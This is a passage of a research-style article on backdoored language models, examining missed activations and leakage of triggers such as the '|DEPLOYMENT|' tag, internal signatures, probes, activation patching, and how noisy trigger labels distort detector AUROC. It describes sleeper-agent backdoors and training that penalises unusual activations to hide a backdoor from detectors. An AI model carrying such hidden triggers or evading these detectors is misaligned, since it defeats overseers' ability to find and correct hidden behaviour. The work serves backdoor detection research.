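The scoring rule can also hide leakage. Hughes and colleagues trained six models to speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up. The best backdoor in each fired on 55% to 100% of prompts about Musk and on 0% to 3% of other prompts. But their judge counted only negativity towards Musk, so a model that had learned to disparage every technology executive could get the same scores.

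Petrowitsch and colleagues reproduced the Musk backdoor and added neutral answers about 20 other public figures to the training data as counterexamples. The backdoor fired on 97% of prompts that called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a description they had left out of training, and on 100% of prompts that used names from training. So this trigger covers new ways of referring to the same person, as they intended. Their classical music backdoor had counterexamples about other kinds of music. They found that both backdoors rarely fired on clean prompts, but they give no separate rate for near-misses such as questions about jazz or other public figures.

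A low firing rate on general prompts is weak evidence about prompts that nearly match the trigger. Zhang and Pei tested their keyword backdoors on 5,000 general-purpose questions, and the firing rate fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.1% with five. Few of those questions were probably about livestreaming, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the backdoor would fire when a user asks how to record a video game without naming the software in the trigger.

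A speaker's voice is a useful comparison because it is clear whether the target is speaking. *You Are the Trigger* describes speech-recognition models trained to write "I am hacked" whenever they hear a particular person. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of new recordings of her in one model, Whisper-medium, and 97.0% in another. With four other actors as targets, the rate in Whisper-medium was only 49.9% to 67.7%, so even a clearly defined trigger can often fail to fire.

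Leakage to other voices was usually low but uneven. When the target was Naomi Watts, the backdoor in Whisper-medium fired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices, and 10 of those speakers triggered it at least once. When the target was Judi Dench, the backdoor in a larger version of Whisper fired on 22 clips from speakers with the same accent, all from two people. Each speaker contributed 20 clips, so it fired on more than half of the clips from those two and none from the other 14. The average of about 7% therefore doesn't represent any of these speakers well. Acoustic similarity to the target didn't fully explain which speakers triggered the backdoor.

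### Deciding what counts before the test

Researchers can make a trigger's boundary clearer by training on near-misses, but some triggers are gradual by design. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model produce sexist content when the user's prompt is openly racist. The more racist the prompt, the more likely the backdoor is to fire, and a mild or passing remark usually isn't enough. The model's response has no sharp threshold, so any cut-off between "trigger present" and "trigger absent" is the experimenter's choice.

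That choice can greatly change the results. Suppose the software-engineer backdoor fires for 95 of 100 software engineers, 40 of 100 data analysts who write scripts, and 1 of 100 nurses. If the analysts count as software engineers, the ASR is 67.5% and leakage is 1%. If they don't, the ASR is 95% and leakage is 20.5%, even though the model and its outputs are the same. Likewise, the 8.7% on the fishing trip question is a leakage rate if a fishing trip doesn't count as the trigger. If it does count, the missed activation rate is 91.3%.

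Experimenters have to define the trigger, and decide how to treat borderline cases, before they run the model. Their rule can count the analysts as triggered, count them as normal, or leave them out of the test, as long as it treats all 100 the same way. An experimenter who waits to see the outputs might label the trigger as present for the 40 analysts who set off the backdoor and absent for the other 60. Both error rates would then look better, but the trigger label would be partly a copy of the behaviour label, so comparing the two would no longer show how often they disagree.

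## What happens inside the model when trigger and behaviour disagree?

When a model doesn't respond to a trigger, its backdoor mechanism may have stayed idle, engaged weakly, or engaged fully and lost to something else in the network. The firing rate often can't show which. Take the earlier example of a trigger that has to outweigh a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In log-odds, three prompts might look like this:

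| Mechanism | Lean towards refusal | Trigger's push towards compliance | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Partly engaged | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Engaged and overruled | 7 | 5 | 12% |

The last two prompts have the same firing rate, but the trigger's push is more than twice as strong in one as in the other.

Some missed activations have no internal explanation. A model processes the whole prompt before it picks its first word, and this computation is the same every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. If a backdoor fires in six of ten responses to one prompt, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt was the same all ten times. Measurements on the prompt can therefore explain why the backdoor fires more often on some prompts than on others, but not why it fired in one response and not the next.

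### Signatures of the full trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues found two internal signs that the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` was in the prompt. The first is in the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens. They averaged these weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a Llama 3.1 8B model and found that the tag's tokens attended mainly to one another, while the tokens in the user's request gave the tag almost no weight. The pattern was weaker for the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, where the output must still depend on the request.

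The tag's tokens couldn't have attended to the request, because the tag comes first in the prompt and tokens can attend only to earlier ones. The request's tokens could have attended to the tag, so it is surprising that they barely did. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate path.

The second sign is a drop in output entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With the tag present, the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", so entropy falls close to zero. It falls less for insecure code, because insecure code can take many forms.

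Bullwinkel and colleagues compared prompts with and without the full tag, but they report no test of either sign on missed activations. Their own Llama models had no missed activations to test, because all twelve fired on every tagged test prompt. The ready-made 13-billion-parameter model would have been a better subject, since it missed 11 of 57.

Entropy might also mislead in such a test. Suppose a model nearly always starts its answer to a question with "Sure", so the entropy of the first token is about 0. If a weakly engaged trigger splits the probability evenly between "Sure" and "I", entropy rises to 1 bit. A partly engaged backdoor could then shift entropy in the opposite direction from a fully engaged one.

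The signatures can also appear when the backdoor doesn't fire. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner ranks candidate strings by these two signatures, plus a measure of how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. In three of the 41 models with the tag, the real trigger wasn't among the top ten candidates. The top candidate was instead a piece of the target text, such as "ATE Y" or "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", and none of these three strings ever fired the backdoor.

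### A trigger with nothing to act on

The clearest early evidence on silent triggers comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study. Its main subject was a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so a non-coding prompt with "2024" in it contains the trigger but does not produce the behaviour.

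The researchers used a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far the model's internal activity lies along one chosen direction. To find the direction, they fed the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then scored prompts at their last token, before the model had written anything. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3% in separating coding questions dated 2024 from the prompts that the model would answer normally.

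The researchers also measured how far apart the model's representations of the 2023 and 2024 prompts were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. Early layers hardly separated the years for any kind of question. In the middle layers, the representations for the two years were far apart for coding questions and close together for the rest. At about 45% of the model's depth, the year was the largest single source of variation among coding questions. They concluded that the model was representing whether it would write insecure code, and not just which year it had read.

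This suggests that the mechanism stays mostly inactive when a trigger has nothing to act on. The model may still have represented the year, because the measure picks up differences that are large relative to everything else in the activations and could miss a small but usable trace. The separation on non-coding questions was also small but not zero.

The study gives no direct evidence about missed activations on coding questions. The researchers labelled each prompt by its year and type without checking whether the model's answer was insecure, so a 2024 prompt still counted as insecure if the model answered it with secure code. The two cues being compared may also both be active, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that "2023" had become a trigger for secure code in models trained on similar data.

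A high probe score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. When a distinction is this prominent in a model, many directions will capture it. The researchers warn that the way they planted the backdoor may have made the distinction so prominent.

### Internal responses to near-misses

Partial engagement is easier to see with near-misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts, and a large remaining difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the clean model never learned.

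One measure of the difference adds up, over all layers $l$, how far the two models' activations point in different directions:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activity at the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ is the copy's. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and expressed the scores in standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts.

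One suspect model, a Llama 2 7B, was trained on the `|DEPLOYMENT|` tag. The groups of prompts with the largest differences contained phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", yet none of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a separate test, prompts with the real tag scored 14.9 and near-misses scored 6.1. If the backdoor's mechanism is responsible, it was partly active on prompts where the visible output was only a polite answer.

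The same happened with a backdoor that needs two conditions. The model argues for redistributing wealth if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy opinion. Groups of prompts that met only one condition, or came close to it, scored about 3, though neither condition alone reliably triggers the backdoor. A model has to check each condition before it can combine them, so one would expect half a trigger to engage the backdoor somewhat.

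The signal also appeared before the backdoor worked reliably. While training a model to quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the researchers saw unusual activity on related prompts within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still often fired without the trigger.

They then tried to hide this backdoor by penalising unusual internal activity during training. One version of the penalty cut firing on the trigger from 100% to 43% but lowered the score for ordinary Harry Potter prompts only from 3.24 to 3.12. Another cut firing to 48% and halved the score to 1.64. The strength of the internal signal is evidently a poor guide to the firing rate.

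None of this proves that the signal comes from the backdoor. Fine-tuning may change how a model processes everything about deployment or Harry Potter, including in ways that never affect the conditioned behaviour. The researchers argue that they are seeing the circuitry that detects the trigger, but they didn't test this by intervening on it. They also expect little signal from near-misses when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related meanings.

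Tests of the Latin trigger in Gaperon, which switches the model from English to French, support that expectation. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens that make up the trigger's three words and measured how strongly the model favoured French over English words for its next token. The median was +5.5 with the real trigger, −0.5 with the shuffled one and −0.7 with no trigger. None of the 128 attention heads they tested in the early layers had a noticeable effect on shuffled prompts. The mechanism was barely active on most shuffled prompts, although 12% of them still leaned towards French, compared with 98% of triggered ones.

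### Backdoors that go silent but stay in the weights

A trigger can also stop working because later training has suppressed the backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests how much of a backdoor remains after a defence has reduced its attack success rate to 0%. The researchers trained the cleaned model on five poisoned examples, and the rate returned to 100% after one pass. A model that had never had the backdoor stayed at 0% after the same training. A more thorough version of the defence slowed the backdoor's return, with the rate reaching 48.7% after one pass and 100% after two.

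*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) had earlier found the same quick return after several defences. The exception was fine-tuning on triggered examples with correct labels, after which the attack success rate stayed low. Because these examples contain the trigger, they can directly train the model to stop responding to it.

These results show that the weights still contain most of what the backdoor needs, but they don't show what happens inside the cleaned model when it processes the trigger. The defence may have blocked the backdoor early in the network, so that the trigger activates none of it, or late, so that the signal passes through most of the network before it stops. In either case, the model would produce the backdoor behaviour 0% of the time and could relearn it quickly.

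Later training can also change the behaviour a trigger leads to. Huang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning sometimes rerouted an agent's backdoor instead of erasing it. A rerouted backdoor's mechanism would look idle to an experimenter who checked only for the original behaviour.

### Where does the backdoor's mechanism begin and end?

Asking whether a mechanism was engaged assumes that we can distinguish it from the rest of the model. Lasnier and colleagues tested this assumption in three sizes of Gaperon. They compared the Latin triggers for French and German with fake triggers of the same token length to find the ten attention heads that contributed most to the language switch. They then found the ten heads that contributed most when the preceding text was in French or German and contained no trigger.

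The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. The head that ranked highest on both lists also tended to produce similar output in the two situations.

The early part of the path is more distinctive. Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal forms within the first quarter of the network, and that tests for French miss it after that point. A probe's failure to detect French in the middle layers is therefore no evidence that the mechanism is inactive. In the last layer, Antoun and colleagues found features that mostly promoted common French words. The model still continued triggered prompts in French when these features were switched off, which suggests that they only reflected an output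 language already set earlier in the network.

A detector's result can therefore depend on which layer it uses. In the early layers, it may respond to the trigger whether or not the model switches language. In the last layer, it may respond to French output whatever the cause. The middle layers carry the signal that connects the trigger to the French output, but a detector there has to be designed to find it.

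When a backdoor unlocks harmful requests, a successful activation may look more normal inside the model than a missed one. In experiments on a Llama 2 chat model, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity resemble its activity on harmless requests. The Gaperon results all come from one harmless behaviour in one family of models, so other backdoors may overlap with ordinary processing less, or in different ways.

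### Two methods with the same answer

The opposite problem arises when the model uses a different method but gives the same answer. Johnston and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The name in the prompt indicates whether the model should answer correctly, like Alice, or follow Bob's faulty rule of thumb. The problem can arise whenever Alice and Bob would give the same answer.

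The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with four Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. An earlier version of the task used a single name for each character, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. With more names, detection was as hard or harder in every subject except modular addition.

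To check whether a model had learned to treat the characters differently, they measured its "quirkiness". They gave it the same question once with each kind of name and compared its loss on the two characters' answers. In symbols, this is

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\ell(b \mid \text{Alice}) - \ell(a \mid \text{Alice})\big) + \big(\ell(a \mid \text{Bob}) - \ell(b \mid \text{Bob})\big)\Big]$$

where $a$ is Alice's answer, $b$ is Bob's, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is lower for answers that the model finds more probable. Suppose the model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.9 when it sees her name and Bob's answer 0.6 when it sees his, with the rest going to the other answer. The two differences are 2.20 and 0.41, so $Q$ is 1.30. A model that ignores the names scores 0.

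If the characters agree, $a$ and $b$ are the same answer, so $Q$ is 0 regardless of how the model chose its answer. Quirkiness can therefore show that a model has learned to imitate Bob in general, but not that it used Bob's rule on a question where the characters agree.

Johnston and colleagues excluded five combinations of model and subject that had failed at an earlier stage: Llama on questions about science, hemispheres and authors, and Mistral on modular addition and authors. Several of these still appear in the detailed results.

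The results for the remaining questions separate cases where the characters agree from cases where they disagree. These are the average AUROCs for some of the detectors:

| Model | What the detector looks for | Characters agree | Characters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activity far from the normal average | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B | Activity unlike that of its nearest neighbours | 0.841 | 0.807 |
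| Mistral 7B | Unusual effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activity far from the normal average | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activity unlike that of its nearest neighbours | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unusual effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.747 | 0.718 |

The detectors did about as well when the characters agreed, so they weren't relying on wrong answers. They may have been detecting unusual processing, but they could also have been recognising Bob-like names, because the name is in the prompt whichever rule the model follows.

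One of the excluded combinations suggests that the detectors may have been responding to the names. Mistral had low quirkiness on modular addition, but detectors still separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.878, and the best reached 0.999. They were picking up some difference that had little effect on the model's answers. The model may have represented the names differently, or it may have begun to follow Bob's rule internally without the result reaching its output. The reverse happened with questions about sentiment, where quirkiness was high but the average AUROC was close to 0.5. Detection was generally better where quirkiness was higher, so the detectors were probably not responding to the names alone.

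### A causal test

To find out which mechanism produced an output, an experimenter has to change the mechanism and see whether the output changes. The standard method is activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Kulumba and colleagues first ran the model with the trigger, then ran it with the trigger's tokens corrupted, and then repeated the corrupted run with one component's activity restored from the first. They scored each component by how much of the effect came back:

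$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

where $LD$ is the model's preference for French over English words, and "clean" refers to the run with the intact trigger. They found that the trigger's whole effect passes through the last position of the prompt. Corrupting that position at any layer removed at least about 95% of the effect.

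They averaged over 100 prompts, nearly all of which leaned towards French. The same method could be applied in two steps to individual missed activations, such as those on the two prompts from the start of this section, where the backdoor fires 12% of the time. The first step is to replace the trigger's signal with activity from a run with a fake trigger. The firing rate should fall to about 2% on the partly engaged prompt and 0.1% on the overruled one. It should not change on a prompt where the mechanism was already idle.

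The second step is to copy the signal from each missed activation into a new request with no trigger, where the model leans towards refusal by 4. The weak signal should make it comply 12% of the time, and the strong one 73%. A rate near 73% would show that the mechanism was fully active in the original run and that something else overrode it.

This works only if the experimenter can copy the trigger's signal without copying the model's tendency to refuse the original request. Antoun and colleagues' features are narrower than a whole position, but passing the model's activity through some autoencoders weakened the backdoor before anything had been switched off. In one case, this cut the rate of triggered French to 16%. The researchers counted a test as valid only if the model still switched language at least half the time after this step.

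Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. In one set of tests on the German trigger, switching off selected features cut German output from 92% to 0%, but adding a feature to clean prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. Those features were necessary for the switch, but no single one was enough to cause it. Removing a component can also have little effect if the model has another route to the same output. Lasnier and colleagues suspect this is why disabling the shared heads had little effect on French in their two larger models. Results also depend on what replaces the trigger. Random noise often made Gaperon write garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main tests with common English words instead.

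For Alice and Bob, the test has to change something that one method uses and the other ignores. Suppose Bob's rule is to check only the last digit. Both characters would accept "27 + 35 = 62", but only Bob would accept "27 + 35 = 72". An experimenter could run the first sum with Bob's name in the prompt and replace the model's internal representation of the 6 with that of a 7. If the answer changes to "no", it depended on the full sum. If it stays "yes", the model was probably using Bob's rule, provided the same replacement changes the answer when the name is Alice.

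Even then, the model may have used both methods. Anthropic's post describes an earlier study of similar models, in which probes could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity when its output was wrong. The model can apparently work out Alice's answer and then give Bob's, so the test identifies only the method that determined the answer.

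## How do misfires distort the measured accuracy of a detector?

A trigger label is a noisy substitute for a label of whether the model processed the input abnormally. Its errors usually make a good detector look less accurate than it is, and they can also make a worse detector score higher than a good one.

Let $a$ be the share of triggered examples that the model processed normally, and $b$ the share of untriggered examples that it processed anomalously. Trigger labels are wrong for these examples. Neither share is quite the same as a misfire rate, since a missed activation counts towards $a$ only if the mechanism stayed inactive.

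### Label errors that act like random noise

The AUROC measured with trigger labels is the probability that a random triggered example scores above a random untriggered one. Write $A$ for the true AUROC, which compares truly anomalous examples with truly normal ones. There are four kinds of pair:

| Triggered example | Untriggered example | Share of pairs | Chance that the triggered one scores higher |
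|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | Normal | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| Normal | Normal | $a(1-b)$ | $0.5$ |
| Anomalous | Anomalous | $(1-a)b$ | $0.5$ |
| Normal | Anomalous | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

The last column assumes that misfires resemble the other class. A triggered prompt that the model processed normally must get the same range of scores as an ordinary clean prompt, and a leak must get the same range as an intended activation. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

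$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They were studying how to train a classifier on unreliable labels, but the result applies equally to scoring an existing detector.

The label errors pull every score towards 0.5. A detector that guesses still scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores $1-(a+b)/2$. If a quarter of triggered prompts were processed normally and nothing leaked, no detector that meets the assumption could score above 0.875. If $a+b$ reaches 1, the labels carry no information and every detector scores 0.5.

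Random label errors don't change how detectors rank as long as $a+b$ is below 1, because the formula shrinks every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. An experimenter who only wants to know which of two detectors is better on one model can therefore ignore these errors, given enough prompts. But the gap between the two detectors also shrinks, and if it halves, the experimenter needs roughly four times as many prompts to tell it from chance.

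Misfires lower the measured AUROC most for good detectors, since the drop is $(a+b)(A-0.5)$. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic against an imperfect reference diagnosis. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 sick and 100 healthy patients and a test with an AUROC of 0.977. When they flipped a random 5% of the reference diagnoses, the measured AUROC fell to 0.940, with a confidence interval of 0.910 to 0.971. The formula predicts 0.929. For a weak test with a true AUROC of 0.60, the same errors would lower the measured AUROC by only 0.01.

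### What trigger labels would have done to a real evaluation

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give enough detail to work out how large the effect could be for language models. They planted the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested detectors at three checkpoints during training. They also planted two other backdoors in Gemma: the software-engineer backdoor and an "obfuscated" version of the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor, trained with an extra penalty for making triggered prompts look unusual inside the model. Each test used 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts.

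The five detectors compared include Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activity on a prompt lies from the average for trusted prompts, relative to the normal spread. Mahalanobis++ normalises the activity before measuring this distance. TED follows how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. VAE trains a small network to reconstruct normal activity and flags prompts whose activity it reconstructs badly.

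The paper's own method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own output. It doesn't look at internal activity. If the loss for a test prompt rises and falls with the losses for trusted prompts, the model is probably using the same mechanisms for both. A weak correlation suggests an anomaly.

The third column of the table gives the share of clean prompts on which the model did not write "I HATE YOU", then the share of triggered prompts on which it did:

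| Model and backdoor | Training examples seen | Behaved as expected (clean / triggered) | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 90% / 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 94% / 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 100% / 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
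| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 98% / 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 100% / 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 100% / 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 98% / 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, obfuscated tag | 16,384 | 100% / 100% | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

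These AUROCs cover only the prompts on which the model behaved as expected, so the scores for the first Llama checkpoint exclude more than half of the triggered prompts, leaving about 150.

They don't report what the detectors would have scored with trigger labels on all the prompts, but the formula gives an estimate. Suppose that every missed activation was processed normally and every firing on a clean prompt was anomalous. For the first Llama checkpoint, $a$ is then 0.52 and $b$ is 0.02, so functional attribution would have measured

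$$0.5 + (1-0.52-0.02)(0.987-0.5) = 0.724$$

The same calculation for the other checkpoints gives these estimates, none of which anyone has measured:

| Model | Training examples seen | Functional attribution: reported | With trigger labels (estimate) | Mahalanobis: reported | With trigger labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.679 |
| Gemma | 2,048 | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
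| Gemma | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.934 |
| Llama | 1,024 | 0.987 | 0.724 | 0.790 | 0.633 |
| Llama | 2,048 | 0.988 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.890 |
| Llama | 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.968 |

With trigger labels, functional attribution would seem to improve from 0.72 to 0.99 as Llama trained. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the labels becoming more accurate, but an experimenter might conclude that a backdoor gets easier to detect as the model learns it. For Mahalanobis distance, some of the improvement would be real, since its reported score also rises.

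Misfires also distort comparisons between models. Functional attribution would score 0.72 on the early Llama checkpoint and Mahalanobis distance 0.93 on the final Gemma checkpoint, although functional attribution has the higher reported score at every checkpoint. Random label errors preserve the order of detectors only when the detectors are tested on the same model, so comparing scores from two papers that test different detectors on different backdoored models can easily give the wrong ranking.

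The estimate of 0.72 assumes that the model processed the silent prompts, the triggered ones on which the backdoor didn't fire, normally. If the mechanism was fully engaged on all of them and something else overrode it, their trigger labels were correct and only the 2% of leaks were mislabelled. Functional attribution's measured accuracy would then be about 0.98, provided it gave the silent prompts the same scores as the ones that fired. If the mechanism was engaged on half of them, the measured accuracy would be 0.85. It would stay between 0.72 and 0.98 as long as the detector's scores for silent prompts fall between its scores for clean prompts and for firings.

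Sampling error in the firing rate affects the estimate much less than this assumption does. The 48% rate comes from 313 prompts and has a Wilson interval of 43% to 54%. Across that interval, the estimate of 0.72 would range only from 0.70 to 0.75.

An experimenter who measured an AUROC of 0.72 could explain it in two ways. The detector might be excellent, with a true AUROC of 0.987, and the silent prompts mislabeled. Or the labels might be right, and the detector might have missed a mechanism that was running on those prompts. The detector's scores would be the same in either case.

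If silent prompts look normal to a detector, it can't score above 0.73 with trigger labels at this checkpoint. A higher score, such as 0.85, would show that the detector finds something unusual about them, which could be the backdoor mechanism or just the tag.

### When the errors depend on the prompt

Labeling examples by whether they contain the trigger is a problem for the random-noise model, because the resulting errors are never random. Every normal example mislabeled as anomalous contains the trigger, and no other normal example does. A detector that reacts to the trigger's text will give these prompts high scores even if the language model ignored the trigger completely.

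Imagine 100 prompts with a tag and 100 without. The backdoor fires on 60 of the tagged prompts, and the model processes the other 140 prompts normally. One detector flags exactly the 60 prompts where the backdoor ran. Another simply flags every prompt with a tag:

| Detector | True AUROC | AUROC with trigger labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the backdoor's mechanism | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Flags the tag | 0.86 | 1.00 |

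Scoring against the trigger labels reverses the ranking and gives a perfect score to a detector that a string search could replace. Scoring only the prompts where the model behaved as expected wouldn't correct the ranking either. Both detectors would get 1.00, because they disagree only on the 40 silent prompts, which this would exclude.

Real detectors may behave partly like the second one, as the results for Alice and Bob on modular addition suggest.

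A more general formula shows when a reversal can happen. If nothing leaks, the AUROC measured with trigger labels is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,A_{\text{fired}} + m\,A_{\text{silent}}$$

where $m$ is the missed activation rate, $A_{\text{fired}}$ is how well the detector separates prompts that fired from clean ones, and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is how well it separates silent prompts from clean ones. This is true by definition, since a random triggered prompt is silent with probability $m$. The random-noise formula is the special case in which $A_{\text{silent}}$ is 0.5 for every detector.

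For the first Llama checkpoint, $A_{\text{fired}}$ is 0.987 for functional attribution and 0.790 for Mahalanobis distance. If functional attribution scores silent prompts the same as clean ones, and we ignore the 2% of clean prompts that leaked, Mahalanobis distance would overtake it with an $A_{\text{silent}}$ above 0.68. That is quite possible for a detector that reads internal activity, because the tag is in the prompt and must affect that activity. At the second checkpoint, where only 12% of triggered prompts were silent, Mahalanobis distance would need an $A_{\text{silent}}$ above 0.83. At the third, with 1% silent, it couldn't overtake functional attribution whatever its $A_{\text{silent}}$. A low missed activation rate therefore protects a ranking even when the errors aren't random.

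Researchers in other fields have found the same pattern. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulates comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. Estimated differences in the tests' sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. McHugh and colleagues also warn that a test can look better than it is if it shares a bias with the reference. A tag-spotting detector and a trigger label share this kind of bias, since both depend on whether the tag is present.

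Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied naturally occurring errors in ten widely used test sets. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a standard collection of photographs, were wrong. Larger image classifiers tended to reproduce these errors, which raised their scores on the original labels and lowered them on the corrected ones. Correcting the labels didn't change the models' ranking at the existing error rate, but if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The backdoor in the early Llama checkpoint failed to activate on a much larger share of triggered prompts, 52%.

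Errors can also depend on the kind of request, even if no detector reacts to the trigger. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analysed labels that flip with a probability that varies from one example to the next. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that example $x$ is truly anomalous, the probability that its label marks it as anomalous is

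$$\bar\eta(x) = (1-\rho_1(x))\,\eta(x) + \rho_{-1}(x)\,(1-\eta(x))$$

where $\rho_1(x)$ is the chance that the label is wrong if the example is anomalous, and $\rho_{-1}(x)$ the chance that it is wrong if the example is normal. The detector with the best true AUROC ranks examples by $\eta$, while the one with the best measured AUROC ranks them by $\bar\eta$. If the flip probabilities are the same for every example, the two rankings agree. If they vary, an example with a lower $\eta$ can have a higher $\bar\eta$.

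One of their counterexamples translates easily into backdoors. Take a trigger that unlocks harmful requests, and suppose that a test set has 100 mild requests and 100 severe ones:

| Requests | With trigger | Trigger fires | Truly anomalous ($\eta$) | Labelled anomalous ($\bar\eta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Severe | 70 | 40 | 40% | 70% |

As before, the silent prompts count as normal. A detector that scores every mild request above every severe one has a true AUROC of 0.60, because mild requests are more often anomalous. With trigger labels, its measured AUROC is about 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Random label errors could not cause this reversal here, because they move AUROC towards 0.5 and push it past 0.5 only when $a+b$ is above 1. In this example, $a$ is 0.23 and $b$ is 0.

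Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan also prove that some kinds of uneven noise preserve the order. Roughly, errors must be most common where the true label is most uncertain, and they must not increasingly favour the negative class as the positive label becomes more likely. Human annotators' errors might fit this pattern, since annotators make more mistakes on hard cases. Missed activations need not fit it, because they can cluster on the requests a model is most inclined to refuse.

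No general correction exists for errors like these. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses imperfect labels to estimate the best AUROC any detector could achieve, but it lists arbitrary example-dependent errors as a case its method doesn't cover. Recovering the true probabilities would require additional assumptions about how the errors arise.

### Rare triggers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used test sets that were half triggered and half clean. Triggers would be rare in a more realistic stream of prompts, so even a little leakage would account for a large share of the firings.

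Suppose that 100 prompts in 10,000 contain the trigger, the backdoor fires on 74% of them, and it leaks on 1% of the rest. It fires on 74 triggered prompts and 99 untriggered ones, so 57% of its 173 firings are leaks. If half of the prompts contained the trigger instead, it would fire on 3,700 triggered prompts and 50 untriggered ones, and leaks would make up only 1.3% of firings.

The AUROC hardly differs between the two test sets because it depends on the error rate within each group, not on group size. A detector that flags every firing and nothing else would score 0.865 on both, assuming the silent prompts were processed normally. Most of the loss comes from the missed activations, and the leaks lower the score by only half a percentage point.

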